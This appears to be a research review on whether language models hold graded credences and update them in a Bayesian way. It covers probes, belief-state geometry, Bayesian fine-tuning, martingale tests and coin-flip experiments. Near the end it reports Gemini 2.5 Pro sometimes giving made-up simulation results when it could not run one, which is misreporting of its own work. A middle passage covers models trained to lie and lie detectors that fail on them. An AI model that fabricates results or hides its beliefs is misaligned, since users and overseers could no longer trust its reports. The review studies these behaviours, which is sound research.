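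Sun and colleagues also trained models on such problems. Rewarding accurate probabilities didn't necessarily improve decisions, and rewarding good decisions improved them without making the stated probabilities more accurate. The researchers suspect that the models learned to choose actions directly from the evidence. Good decisions are therefore weak evidence that a model uses the probability it would state.

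### Confidence in a fact and knowledge around it

Someone who knows that Marcelo Viana was a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union probably knows other things about Viana. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, asked whether a model's confident answers come with this kind of related knowledge. They collected 2,000 facts with about eight related questions each and gave every fact a neighbourhood score:

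score = f × (f_1 × f_2 × … × f_m)^(1/m)

Here f is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and f_1 to f_m are how often it answers each of the m related questions correctly. If a model always answers the main question and seven of eight related questions correctly, but answers the eighth correctly only 10% of the time, the score is 0.75.

Repeated sampling doesn't reveal these differences. One Qwen3 model answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 samples, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% when Xu and colleagues added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell less in the main tests, which used four models. Among facts that a model had always answered correctly, pressure from other agents reduced accuracy by 11–19% for roughly the third with the highest neighbourhood scores, and by 23–29% for those with the lowest. The gap didn't clearly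 shrink in larger models.

One explanation is that a model can give the same answer 30 times with different degrees of confidence. Xu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which raises the probability of the most likely answer. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.95 before this adjustment and the only alternative has 0.05, all 30 samples will still match about 64% of the time. With a probability of 0.999, they will almost always match, but overturning the answer takes evidence about 50 times as strong. The neighbourhood score may therefore identify facts that the model holds with higher probability, which would fit the view that it has graded credences. Or it may just identify subjects with more coverage in the training text.

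Changing an answer under pressure isn't always a mistake, since agreement among several independent witnesses is good evidence. Xu and colleagues also trained a model to give the same answers when they added various kinds of context. On newly learned facts, this raised accuracy under pressure to 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best alternative training. But a model that learns to ignore context may also ignore corrections.

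## Whether models represent such probabilities inside and use them

A model can make good decisions without using the probability it would state, so its outputs can't show how it makes its choices. Researchers also look for probabilities in the activations. To find a credence there, they have to show that the activations encode a suitable probability and that the model uses it. Most published evidence addresses only the first point.

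### What a probe can show

If a probe can tell true statements from false ones, the activations contain something that correlates with truth on those statements. That feature may not represent truth, and later steps in the model may not depend on it.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two well-known kinds of truth probe on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. Azaria and Mitchell's kind is trained on labelled statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". It correctly classified 81–83% of statements in a set of scientific facts it hadn't been trained on. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was only 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes with the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies added to the training data, but accuracy on the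 negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

The other kind, due to Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It learns from pairs made up of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them the values p and q, the loss is

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

The first term rewards values that sum to 1, and the second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. But values of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards certainty even if the model is undecided. This loss is not a proper scoring rule, and at best the probe can recover which statements a model accepts, not how confident it is. It failed to do even that in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, where the probes reached a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50–57%. In two of the three layers tested, they had learned to detect the word "not".

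More varied training data might fix the problem with negation. A deeper problem is that even an accurate, calibrated probe may not measure the model's own credence. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is systematically wrong and reversing his answer. When the uncle is 80% sure a share will rise, it rises only 20% of the time, so the forecaster says 20%. That forecast is well calibrated and based entirely on the uncle, but the uncle acts on his own 80% and buys the share. A probe is like the forecaster because it is trained to be right about the world, whatever the model does with the same activations.

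The remedy is to test what Herrmann and Levinstein call use, by editing the activations and checking whether the model's choices change to match. They describe an early experiment in which Marks and Tegmark edited a supposed truth direction in a model's activations and checked whether the model changed its judgements about which statements were true. This is a narrow test of use, because those judgements are very close to what the probe was trained to detect. Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction differed between positive and negated statements about cities, which is weak evidence against a single representation of truth.

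Some probes seem to track a model's own judgement. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on true and false statements, then applied them to the model's own answers. The readings could differ from the facts, but they predicted whether the model would later retract an answer. This gives some support to the view that models have beliefs, since a belief must be able to be wrong.

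A harder test uses models that say the opposite of what they believe. Cooney (2026, *Did you lie?*) built 13 such models and used their written reasoning to check their hidden beliefs. The study compared four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on token probabilities, and a judge that read the reasoning. When prompts told ordinary models to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, both probes and the classifier got much worse. The judge still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because Cooney chose beliefs that were readable in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

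### Belief states in small transformers

Truth probes are hard to assess partly because nobody knows what credence a language model should have in most claims. With artificial data, researchers can calculate the right probabilities and look for them in a network.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a source that repeats a cycle of three digits: a 0, a 1 and a random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle the source is. After reading "0, 1", the reader knows that the random digit comes next, because no other position in the cycle fits. After "1, 0", two positions are equally likely. Either the 0 was the random digit and a fixed 0 comes next, or the 1 was random and a fixed 1 comes next.

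| Read so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance next digit is 1 | Chance the digit after that is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The rows all give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the digit after that. A good predictor therefore has to keep track of the probabilities in the middle columns, which Shai and colleagues call the belief state. After each new digit, the predictor updates the belief state by Bayes' rule and then advances it one step through the cycle.

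In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer only on the tokens from a hidden Markov model with three states and three possible tokens. The ideal belief states for all possible inputs, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final residual stream to these belief states, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on a fifth of the inputs also worked on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the fitted map sent every input to the middle of the triangle, so the map wasn't creating the pattern by itself.

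In a second process, many belief states shared the same next-token prediction, as in the table. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched distances between the next-token predictions only loosely (R² = 0.31). The full belief state was present in all the layers taken together, but not in any single layer. So a network trained only to predict the next token can represent a good deal more than the next token's probability.

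Shai and colleagues point out that they tested only whether the belief states were present, not whether the network used them for Bayesian updating. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) explain part of the mechanism in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. The exact rule updates on one token at a time, but attention processes all the earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski and colleagues modified the equations for optimal prediction to account for this parallel processing. The modified equations predicted in detail how the trained networks distributed attention over earlier tokens and what shapes their activations formed. They call the result partial Bayesian inference, which seems right because the networks approximate the exact rule without following its steps.

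### Tasks with a known posterior

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, ask how exact such inference can be. They use "Bayesian wind tunnels", tasks where the correct posterior is known and there are too many possibilities to memorize.

One task uses a secret code that replaces each of 20 symbols with another, never using the same replacement twice. After 16 symbols have been shown with their replacements, four replacements remain, so each should get probability 1/4 for a new symbol, an uncertainty of 2 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible codes, and each sequence uses a new one. On average, the uncertainty in a small transformer's predictions was within 0.003 bits of the correct value. A network of about the same size without attention or memory was off by 1.85 bits.

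Matching the uncertainty isn't quite enough, since a model that gave 1/4 to each of four impossible outputs would also have an uncertainty of 2 bits. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions. On new symbols, the transformer misplaced about 2.7% of its probability, which is very good, though it sounds less perfect than the figure of 0.003 bits.

In another task, each sequence began with a description of a new hidden Markov model with five states, and the network had to track it. The average error was 0.000075 bits for sequences of 20 observations, the length used in training, and rose to 0.0125 at 30 and 0.029 at 50. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth increase as evidence that the network learned a general procedure for updating. The increase counts against a solution memorized for 20 positions, but the error of an exact procedure would not grow almost 400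 times. The procedure is better described as a close approximation that gradually becomes less accurate on longer sequences.

How well each design did also depended on the task. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, did as well as a transformer on the code but failed on the hidden Markov models, with an error of 0.41 bits. Mamba, a newer alternative to attention, had about half the error of a comparable transformer on the hidden Markov models but learned more slowly to look up stored pairs. Bayesian predictions on one task therefore don't show that a network has a general method for weighing evidence.

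Removing any one layer from the transformer that learned the code increased its error more than tenfold. This shows that the predictions depend on every layer, but not that they depend on a particular representation of the posterior.

Training a transformer to predict the next token can lead it to compute something close to a posterior and to store it where a linear map can recover it. The same could happen in large language models, but the near-perfect accuracy doesn't carry over to them, because these networks had unlimited data from simple processes, while nobody can list the hidden states behind ordinary text. Shai and colleagues expect that a full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could hold only a compressed version.

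The word "belief" is also partly an analogy. These belief states concern the hidden source of a sequence, such as the source's position in a cycle. In a language model, the closest equivalent would be the probability that a forum poster wrote the page, rather than a credence that the Moon landings were staged.

### A hidden variable planted in ordinary-looking text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) uses text that is closer to real language than the toy processes are. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the teacher, generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. At every token, Jerpelea steered the teacher by adding one of eight vectors to its activations. The vectors came from eight unrelated features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features.

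The hidden variable was the active feature, one of eight that Jerpelea arranged in a ring. At each token there was a 95% chance of keeping the current feature and a 2.5% chance of moving to each of its two neighbours. The result reads more or less like web text, and the hidden variable changes about every 20 tokens.

This design lets us calculate the probability an ideal observer should assign to each feature. The observer knows the rules of the ring and the teacher's exact token probabilities under each feature. Suppose the observer is certain that feature 3 was active at the last token. Before seeing the next token, it assigns probabilities of 0.95 to feature 3 and 0.025 each to features 2 and 4. If that token is twice as probable under feature 4 as under the other two, the probabilities become 0.927 for feature 3, 0.024 for feature 2 and 0.049 for feature 4.

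Jerpelea trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer, the student, on the documents alone, and fitted a linear map from its activations to the observer's probabilities. At the best layer, the map had an R² of 0.49. The feature with the highest predicted probability was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. The student could hardly have matched the observer, because only the observer had access to the teacher.

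Two control students help explain this result. One learned from text the teacher wrote without steering, and its activations had a low R² but still predicted the feature better than chance. The other learned from text in which the hidden variable could jump to any of the other seven features instead of only to a neighbour. When Jerpelea tested it on the original documents, it reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. So most of the original student's success came from recognizing which feature was active, and knowing the rules of the ring added only about 0.08 to the R². This advantage disappeared in the part of each document before the first change of feature, where knowing the ring is no help, as one would expect if the student was combining a prior from the ring with the evidence from each token.

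The student's internal representations of the features also reflected the ring. Jerpelea averaged the student's activations for each feature, using only text before the first change so that a previous feature couldn't affect the averages. A circle with the features in the right order accounted for 38% of the variation between the eight averages. The true order fitted best of all 2,520 ways to arrange eight features on a ring. In the control students, it didn't fit unusually well.

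This is the best evidence here that a network trained on something like natural text tracks a hidden variable in a roughly Bayesian way. But the variable was artificial, the student was small, and Jerpelea ran no causal experiments, so the student may not use these probabilities to predict the next token.

### Teaching a model to answer like a Bayesian

A more direct test of whether models use such probabilities is a task in which a model has to infer what someone wants and act on it. Qiu and colleagues developed the task, and two of them describe the work in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026). In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, who then reveals which flight was the right choice. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user's preferences about these features stay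 fixed, and the model is never shown them.

A Bayesian program can do this task optimally. It assigns a probability to every possible set of preferences, updates the probabilities after each choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility. For a simple case, suppose the program is 70% confident that the user minds only about price and 30% confident that the user minds only about duration. On scales from 0 to 1, flight A has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.9, while flight B has a price of 0.8 and a duration of 0.1. The expected utilities are

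A: −(0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = −0.41
B: −(0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) = −0.59

so the program recommends A. If the user's choices reverse the two credences, the expected utilities become −0.69 and −0.31, and the program recommends B.

In the last round, the Bayesian program picked the user's preferred flight 81% of the time. All the language models that Qiu and colleagues tested did significantly worse, and many stopped improving after a single round. People improved more than most of the models but also did worse than the program.

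The researchers then fine-tuned models on example conversations in two ways. In oracle teaching, the assistant in the examples always recommends the flight the user prefers. In Bayesian teaching, it recommends the flight the Bayesian program would choose, even when the program is wrong. Bayesian teaching worked better, and the improvement carried over to choosing hotels and web shopping.

A model learns more from the program's best guesses, which are sometimes wrong, than from the true answers. Van Steenkiste and Linzen hypothesized that imitating these guesses would teach a model to maintain uncertainty and update its beliefs. Noise in the true answers may also be part of the explanation. The program's answer depends only on information that the model also has, while the true answer depends partly on preferences that the user hasn't yet revealed. Even in the last round, nearly a fifth of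 the true answers differ from an ideal reasoner's.

### Four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, by Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, examines the inside of these fine-tuned models. It sets four requirements, each harder to meet than the one before:

- the model acts as a Bayesian would;
- its activations represent the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes;
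- those beliefs cause its recommendations;
- it turns the beliefs into a recommendation by something like expected utility.

The main tests used three versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters: the ordinary instruction-tuned model, one fine-tuned on the true answers, and one fine-tuned on the Bayesian program's answers.

**Acting.** In the last round, the Bayes-trained model agreed with the program 84% of the time and the truth-trained model 69%. The untuned model was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Changing the order of the earlier rounds did not significantly affect the two fine-tuned models, as Bayes' rule requires. The Bayes-trained model's uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the program's (0.61) than the truth-trained model's did (0.30).

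Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the program's probabilities for the user's preferences from the models' activations. They measured error by KL divergence. A probe that always gave a uniform distribution would have an error between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. For the program's beliefs before the last round, the lowest error was 0.25 for the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 for the truth-trained one. For the untuned model, the errors were close to those of the uniform distribution. In the fine-tuned models, the beliefs became readable around the middle layers.

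To test whether a model uses what it "believes" about, say, price, the researchers tried to change that belief. They averaged the model's activations over the conversations in which the program was most confident that the user preferred high prices (or low ones), then blended this average in equal parts into the activations for a new conversation, across eight layers and 33 tokens. If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should change in exactly those cases where the program's would. The score is the average of the accuracy on cases where the recommendation should change and the accuracy on cases where it should stay the same, so a model whose recommendation never changes gets 0.5.

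The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the truth-trained model 0.52. Replacing the average with a random vector of the same size had almost no effect, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. The edit worked only in some layers. In the upper layers, the probes could still read the belief, but changing it there didn't change the recommendation. This is the uncle problem in a real model, because a researcher using only a probe would have found a "belief" in those layers too.

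**Deciding.** If the two fine-tuned models differed only in their beliefs, giving the truth-trained model the other's beliefs should close the gap in their scores. Tsvilodub and colleagues put the Bayes-trained model's averaged vectors into the truth-trained model, and its score rose from 0.52 to 0.61, well short of the Bayes-trained model's 0.77. The opposite transfer lowered the Bayes-trained model's score to 0.61. So the Bayes-trained model seems both to have better beliefs and to use them better. But a transplanted vector may fit less well in a different network, which could explain some of the shortfall.

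Another test avoids this difficulty. The researchers chose flights by applying the explicit formula for expected utility to the beliefs that the probes had read from each model. For the Bayes-trained model, these choices agreed with the program 86% of the time, hardly better than the model's own 84%. For the truth-trained model, they agreed 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own choices. The truth-trained model apparently had useful information about the user that it failed to act on.

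The researchers also blocked parts of the attention to see how the Bayes-trained model reached its beliefs. Its agreement with the program fell from 84% to 56% when it could only pass information forward from round to round, and to 68% when it could only gather evidence from all the rounds at once. The model therefore seems to rely more on gathering the evidence at once than on updating a posterior after each round, in line with what Piotrowski and colleagues found in much smaller networks.

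Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the Bayes-trained model meets the first two requirements and partly meets the other two, while the truth-trained model meets only the first two. The evidence from other models was weaker. Editing the beliefs had a smaller effect in a Llama model and almost none in a Qwen model. In the Qwen models, the formula improved on the Bayes-trained model's own choices by 7 points and on the truth-trained model's by 6, so there is no sign that Bayesian teaching improved the use of beliefs in those models.

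These results show that a language model can hold graded beliefs about a hidden fact and act on them. The untuned Gemma model had almost none of this structure, so the results don't show that pretraining produces such beliefs. The probes were linear and could have missed beliefs stored in a more complicated form. But the untuned model also chose flights little better than chance, and there is no reason to expect good beliefs about a user from a model that can't do the task. Showing that ordinary training leads to credences would require running the same tests on a model that already does the task well without Bayesian teaching.

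## Whether evidence in the prompt moves the probabilities by the right amount

Suppose a model starts at 0.5 on whether the curator's painting is a forgery and uses the curator's likelihoods for the pigment test. After a positive result, it should move to 0.75. That update is consistent with the model's own prior and likelihoods, but it differs from the outside posterior, which follows from the facts about paintings and is 0.43 if a fifth of such paintings are forgeries.

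Researchers also use a test that requires neither likelihoods nor facts about the paintings. A Bayesian can't expect new evidence to make them more suspicious of a painting on average, so a model whose probabilities drift in a predictable direction isn't updating as a Bayesian would. Passing the test is only weak evidence of Bayesian updating, because a model that stayed at 0.5 regardless of the pigment evidence would also pass.

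### The model's own prior and likelihoods

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared base models with their own numbers. In one of their examples, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker likes to read "social observers". They took three kinds of token probability from the model, each in a fresh context:

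- the prior, which is the probability of each name after "My favourite author is";
- the likelihood, which is the probability of "social observers" when the text has already named the author;
- the posterior, which is the probability of each name when the text has already mentioned social observers.

A model could name any author, so they worked with pairs. Bayes' rule then says that

ln(posterior odds) − ln(prior odds) = ln(likelihood ratio)

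The left side is the update the model makes, and the right side is the update it should make. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the two sides across many pairs of hypotheses and pieces of evidence. The following example shows one update with invented figures.

| | Austen | Shakespeare | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 3 |
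| Posterior | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

The expected update is ln 3, or 1.10. The observed update is ln(0.75/0.5), or 0.41. The model moved towards Austen, but it multiplied the odds by 1.5 instead of the 3 implied by its own likelihoods.

A language model can fail this test even though it always conditions on its prompt in the limited sense described earlier. The likelihood comes from a text that names the author before the evidence, and the posterior comes from a text that gives the evidence first. The model passes only if its probabilities for the two orders are consistent under Bayes' theorem.

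Imran and colleagues made 6,460 such comparisons for each model. The BCC was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters. Across all the models, the BCC correlated strongly with the logarithm of model size (0.906), but it does not measure whether the updates are the right size. A model whose updates were always a third of the required size would still have a perfect BCC of 1.

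The slope of observed against expected updates measures the size of the updates, and it was below 1 for every model. The listed slopes range from 0.295 to 0.482, so evidence that should triple the odds multiplies them by about 1.4 to 1.7. Even the best of the listed models updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

Imran and colleagues don't know why the models updated too little. They suspect the reason is that the evidence phrases were much rarer than the names, since they found smaller slopes where the evidence was less probable. Measurement error could also contribute. If the token probability of "social observers" is a noisy measure of the likelihood, the noise flattens the slope even when the model's updates are right on average. They tested only base models of up to about 14 billion parameters, and they doubt that such token probabilities are necessarily the beliefs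 a model would act on.

Stated probabilities can look better by this standard. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that the posteriors stated by GPT-4o and Claude came close to those calculated from their own stated priors and likelihoods, although the differences were statistically significant. However, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the models assigned the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis. Under Bayes' rule, an infinite ratio leads to certainty whatever the prior, so these cases hardly test whether a model can weigh a prior against evidence.

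### When a non-Bayesian update gives a better answer

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measures the "information processing gap", which is how far a model's update deviates from the Bayesian one. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes the measurement as a KL divergence between the model's posterior and the product of its own priors and likelihoods, over four fixed hypotheses. If a model's own priors and likelihoods give a 0.43 chance of forgery, the gap is zero when it answers 0.43 and about 0.06 when it answers 0.60.

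Chen and colleagues compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, and others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often did better on the task than applying Bayes' rule exactly to the model's own probabilities.

This is possible because Bayes' rule gives the best answer only if the prior and likelihoods are right. Suppose two laboratories report positive tests on the curator's painting, but the second copied the first one's report. The correct probability is still 0.43, while a model that treats the tests as independent goes from 0.2 to 0.69. A model that vaguely discounts second reports and answers 0.5 violates Bayes' rule given its own prior and likelihoods, yet its expected log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.83 for the model that followed the rule.

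Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. Another reading is that the likelihoods a model gives when asked don't accurately reflect whatever it uses to update.

Both could be true, and the result doesn't distinguish between them. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) suggests that a wrong picture might come from training text, which consists mostly of well-justified information, so models rarely see coincidental or conflicting evidence.

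### Drift without new evidence

The martingale property mentioned earlier requires that probabilities don't drift. For coin flips, this means that a predictor's probability of heads on the next flip must equal its present probability of heads on any later flip. A researcher can check this by having the model generate its own flips and averaging its later predictions over many runs.

The earlier rule predicts heads with probability (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), so after three heads in four flips it gives 4/6, or 0.667. If it then generates a flip and adds it to the sequence, its prediction becomes 5/7 after heads and 4/7 after tails. The average is 0.667 × 5/7 + 0.333 × 4/7 = 0.667, so there is no drift. Another predictor might also start at 0.667 but move to 0.8 after heads and 0.6 after tails. Its average is 0.733, so its probability of heads rises on average even though the only added flip is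 one it generated itself.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a drug trial to explain why this matters. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a model to fill in the rest. The order of the patients carries no information, so the model should give patient 51 and patient 100 the same chance of recovery. If the chance changes on average as the model reads the results it has made up, the model is learning from data that don't exist.

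Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, up to GPT-4. After 50 real coin flips, most models showed no clear drift over the next 25 generated flips, as the martingale property requires, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 generated flips. Most models also failed with numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with short descriptions of symptoms and disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This conclusion is sound for exact Bayesian inference, but Chlon and colleagues later showed that a model can violate the martingale property and still predict coin flips almost as well as a Bayesian.

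Kim and colleagues tested whether a model's probabilities drift when it answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context, with its earlier answers visible. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift nearly disappeared when the prompt began with five answers that the model had given independently. Fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones also reduced the drift.

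Averages that settle don't prove that the martingale property holds, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The property applies to every history, and drifts in different histories can cancel out in the average. Suppose that after five answers, option A has a probability of 0.7 in half the runs and 0.3 in the other half. If 0.7 then always rises to 0.8 and 0.3 always falls to 0.2, the average stays at 0.5 even though every change was predictable.

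It is also unclear whose opinion the model settles on. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama's most frequent answer over a long run of repeated answers was right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers asked the question directly. Starting the run with five independent answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Compared with runs without those starting answers, this lowered the calibration error from 0.176 to 0.128 on another test but raised it from 0.127 to 0.197 on the common-sense questions.

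*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that would catch the drifts that cancel out. The measure is the slope of the change in a model's belief plotted against its starting belief. This slope should be zero for a Bayesian, but it is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 in the example above, where starting beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3 change by +0.1 and −0.1. The paper applies the measure to step-by-step reasoning, with a second model judging how confident the text is at the start and at the end. Slopes were commonly positive across forecasting questions, contested opinions and reviews of academic papers, meaning that reasoning tended to strengthen the models' initial views.

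Random errors in the judge's first reading would push the slope below zero, because a reading that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one. That makes the positive slopes more convincing. Where the truth was known, steeper slopes went with lower accuracy, which is hard to explain if the models merely began with overly cautious wording and became bolder once they had worked through the question.

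### Coin flips and forgotten evidence

Anyone can calculate the posterior for a coin without relying on the model. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that all the small open models it tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. When told how often the coin landed on heads, base models typically still gave heads a probability of 60–80%. Showing them flips worked better. Three flips helped, but even 100 didn't bring the predictions all the way to the coin's true bias. This is odd, because a trustworthy statement of the bias is much stronger evidence than three flips.

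In another experiment, the coin's probability of heads dropped from 75% for the first 50 flips to 25% for the next 50. The models' predictions resembled those of a Bayesian who gives older flips less weight, by keeping counts of heads and tails and multiplying both by a number γ before adding each new flip. Ordinary Bayesian updating has γ = 1. The fitted values of γ ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B.

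Suppose γ is 0.5, about the value for the Gemma base model, and the counts of heads and tails both start at 1. After eight heads and then two tails, the forgetful predictor gives heads a probability of 0.25. If the two tails come first, it gives 0.997. Without forgetting, the probability is 0.75 in either order.

Gupta and colleagues describe the models as broadly Bayesian with a slight discount on older flips. That description is generous, because with γ at 0.91 the weights on all past flips add up to about 11 flips, and with γ at 0.31 to fewer than two. Some discounting is sensible when a coin might change, as this one did, but a γ of 0.31 would make sense only if the coin changed about every other flip. Larger Pythia models, up to 12 billion parameters, were no better at using the flips.

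Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 100 flips of a coin with a fixed bias. The models' probabilities generally moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5 and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

The overshoot may come partly from how the probabilities were read out. The instruction-tuned models were prompted to predict the next flip, with heads and tails as the options. As with exam questions, training that rewards correct answers could push nearly all the probability onto the more likely option. This doesn't explain all the results, since the smaller models' predictions also depended on whether the flips arrived one per message or all at once. In a separate task, larger models got better at inferring what type of film viewer had produced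 a set of ratings, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of the viewer's next rating.

Order also matters when the evidence is verbal. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that in simulated trials, the probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when the prompt told the models to update by Bayes' rule. If the weak evidence still points to guilt, it should raise the probability a little. One would expect a fall from a model that averages the strength of the evidence instead of adding it up.

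### Updates on real experimental results

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses published results from biology. A model reads a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. It then reads up to 16 related results and, after each one, gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. Nobody can calculate the correct posterior, but the researchers know whether the hypothesis was true from an experiment withheld from the model. They can check whether, when the model changes its probability by a given amount, the share of hypotheses that turn out true changes to match.

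The study summarizes the size of the models' updates as a slope, which is 1 if the updates are the right size on average. If the slope is 0.5 and a model multiplies its odds by 9 after seeing a result, the outcomes justify multiplying them by only 3. The models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on average raised their probabilities after supporting results and lowered them after conflicting ones. But their updates were larger than the outcomes justified and depended on the order of the results.

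Imran and colleagues also found slopes below 1, but took them to show that models update too little. Imran's slope is the model's update per unit of justified update, while Igoe's is the justified update per unit of the model's update. Noise in the measured likelihoods lowers Imran's slope, and noise in the model's updates lowers Igoe's, so the same model could appear to update too little on one test and too much on the other. The two studies also used very different models and tasks.

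Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell more likely hypotheses from less likely ones, but their Brier scores were no better than those of a forecaster who always says 0.5, mainly because their probabilities were too low overall. Igoe and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a proper scoring rule. Its probabilities became much better calibrated, and one version came closer than any other model to updating by the right amount. When they trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, the calibration carried over but the ability to rank hypotheses didn't.

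### Calculating a posterior

In the coin experiments, the models had to answer without working anything out. Models that can write out their reasoning do much better on problems with a known answer. In *Who is More Bayesian: Humans or ChatGPT?* (2025), Mu, Rawat and colleagues gave three generations of ChatGPT simple classification problems from laboratory experiments on people. GPT-3.5 ignored the prior and was 75% efficient by their measure, while GPT-4 reached 93% and GPT-4o 99%. Most of the later models' errors were algebra mistakes. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning greatly improved inference from evidence but helped much less with choosing which evidence to gather.

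Filbry and colleagues separated the effect of reasoning from the effect of computer code. In their version of Twenty Questions, a model tries to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers, and they compare its posterior with the one implied by its own likelihoods. In their other task, ProteinWorld, they can compare the model's posterior with one that doesn't depend on the model's own likelihoods. The model must identify which of eight invented protein classes a sample belongs to. The prompt gives the prior and the probability distributions that govern the experiments, so the model has everything it needs to apply Bayes' rule.

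Without reasoning, all five models tested made large errors on both tasks after only a few experiments. The newer models often picked the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability. An ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments ended with at least 30 percentage points more probability on the right answer.

The three models that supported reasoning came close to the exact posterior in the simple version of ProteinWorld when reasoning was switched on. Their remaining errors were numerical slips, and they tended to recheck correct answers for thousands of tokens. In Twenty Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

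A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this problem and the need for a simulation, but it sometimes reported made-up results when it couldn't run one. When the researchers let it run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

This shows that ordinary models can apply Bayes' rule very accurately when they have time and tools, even without the training on a Bayesian program's answers that the flight-recommendation models received. It is much weaker evidence about whether a pretrained model acts as a Bayesian prior. On that view, the network updates as it reads, without a written calculation, and Filbry and colleagues' models failed under that condition.

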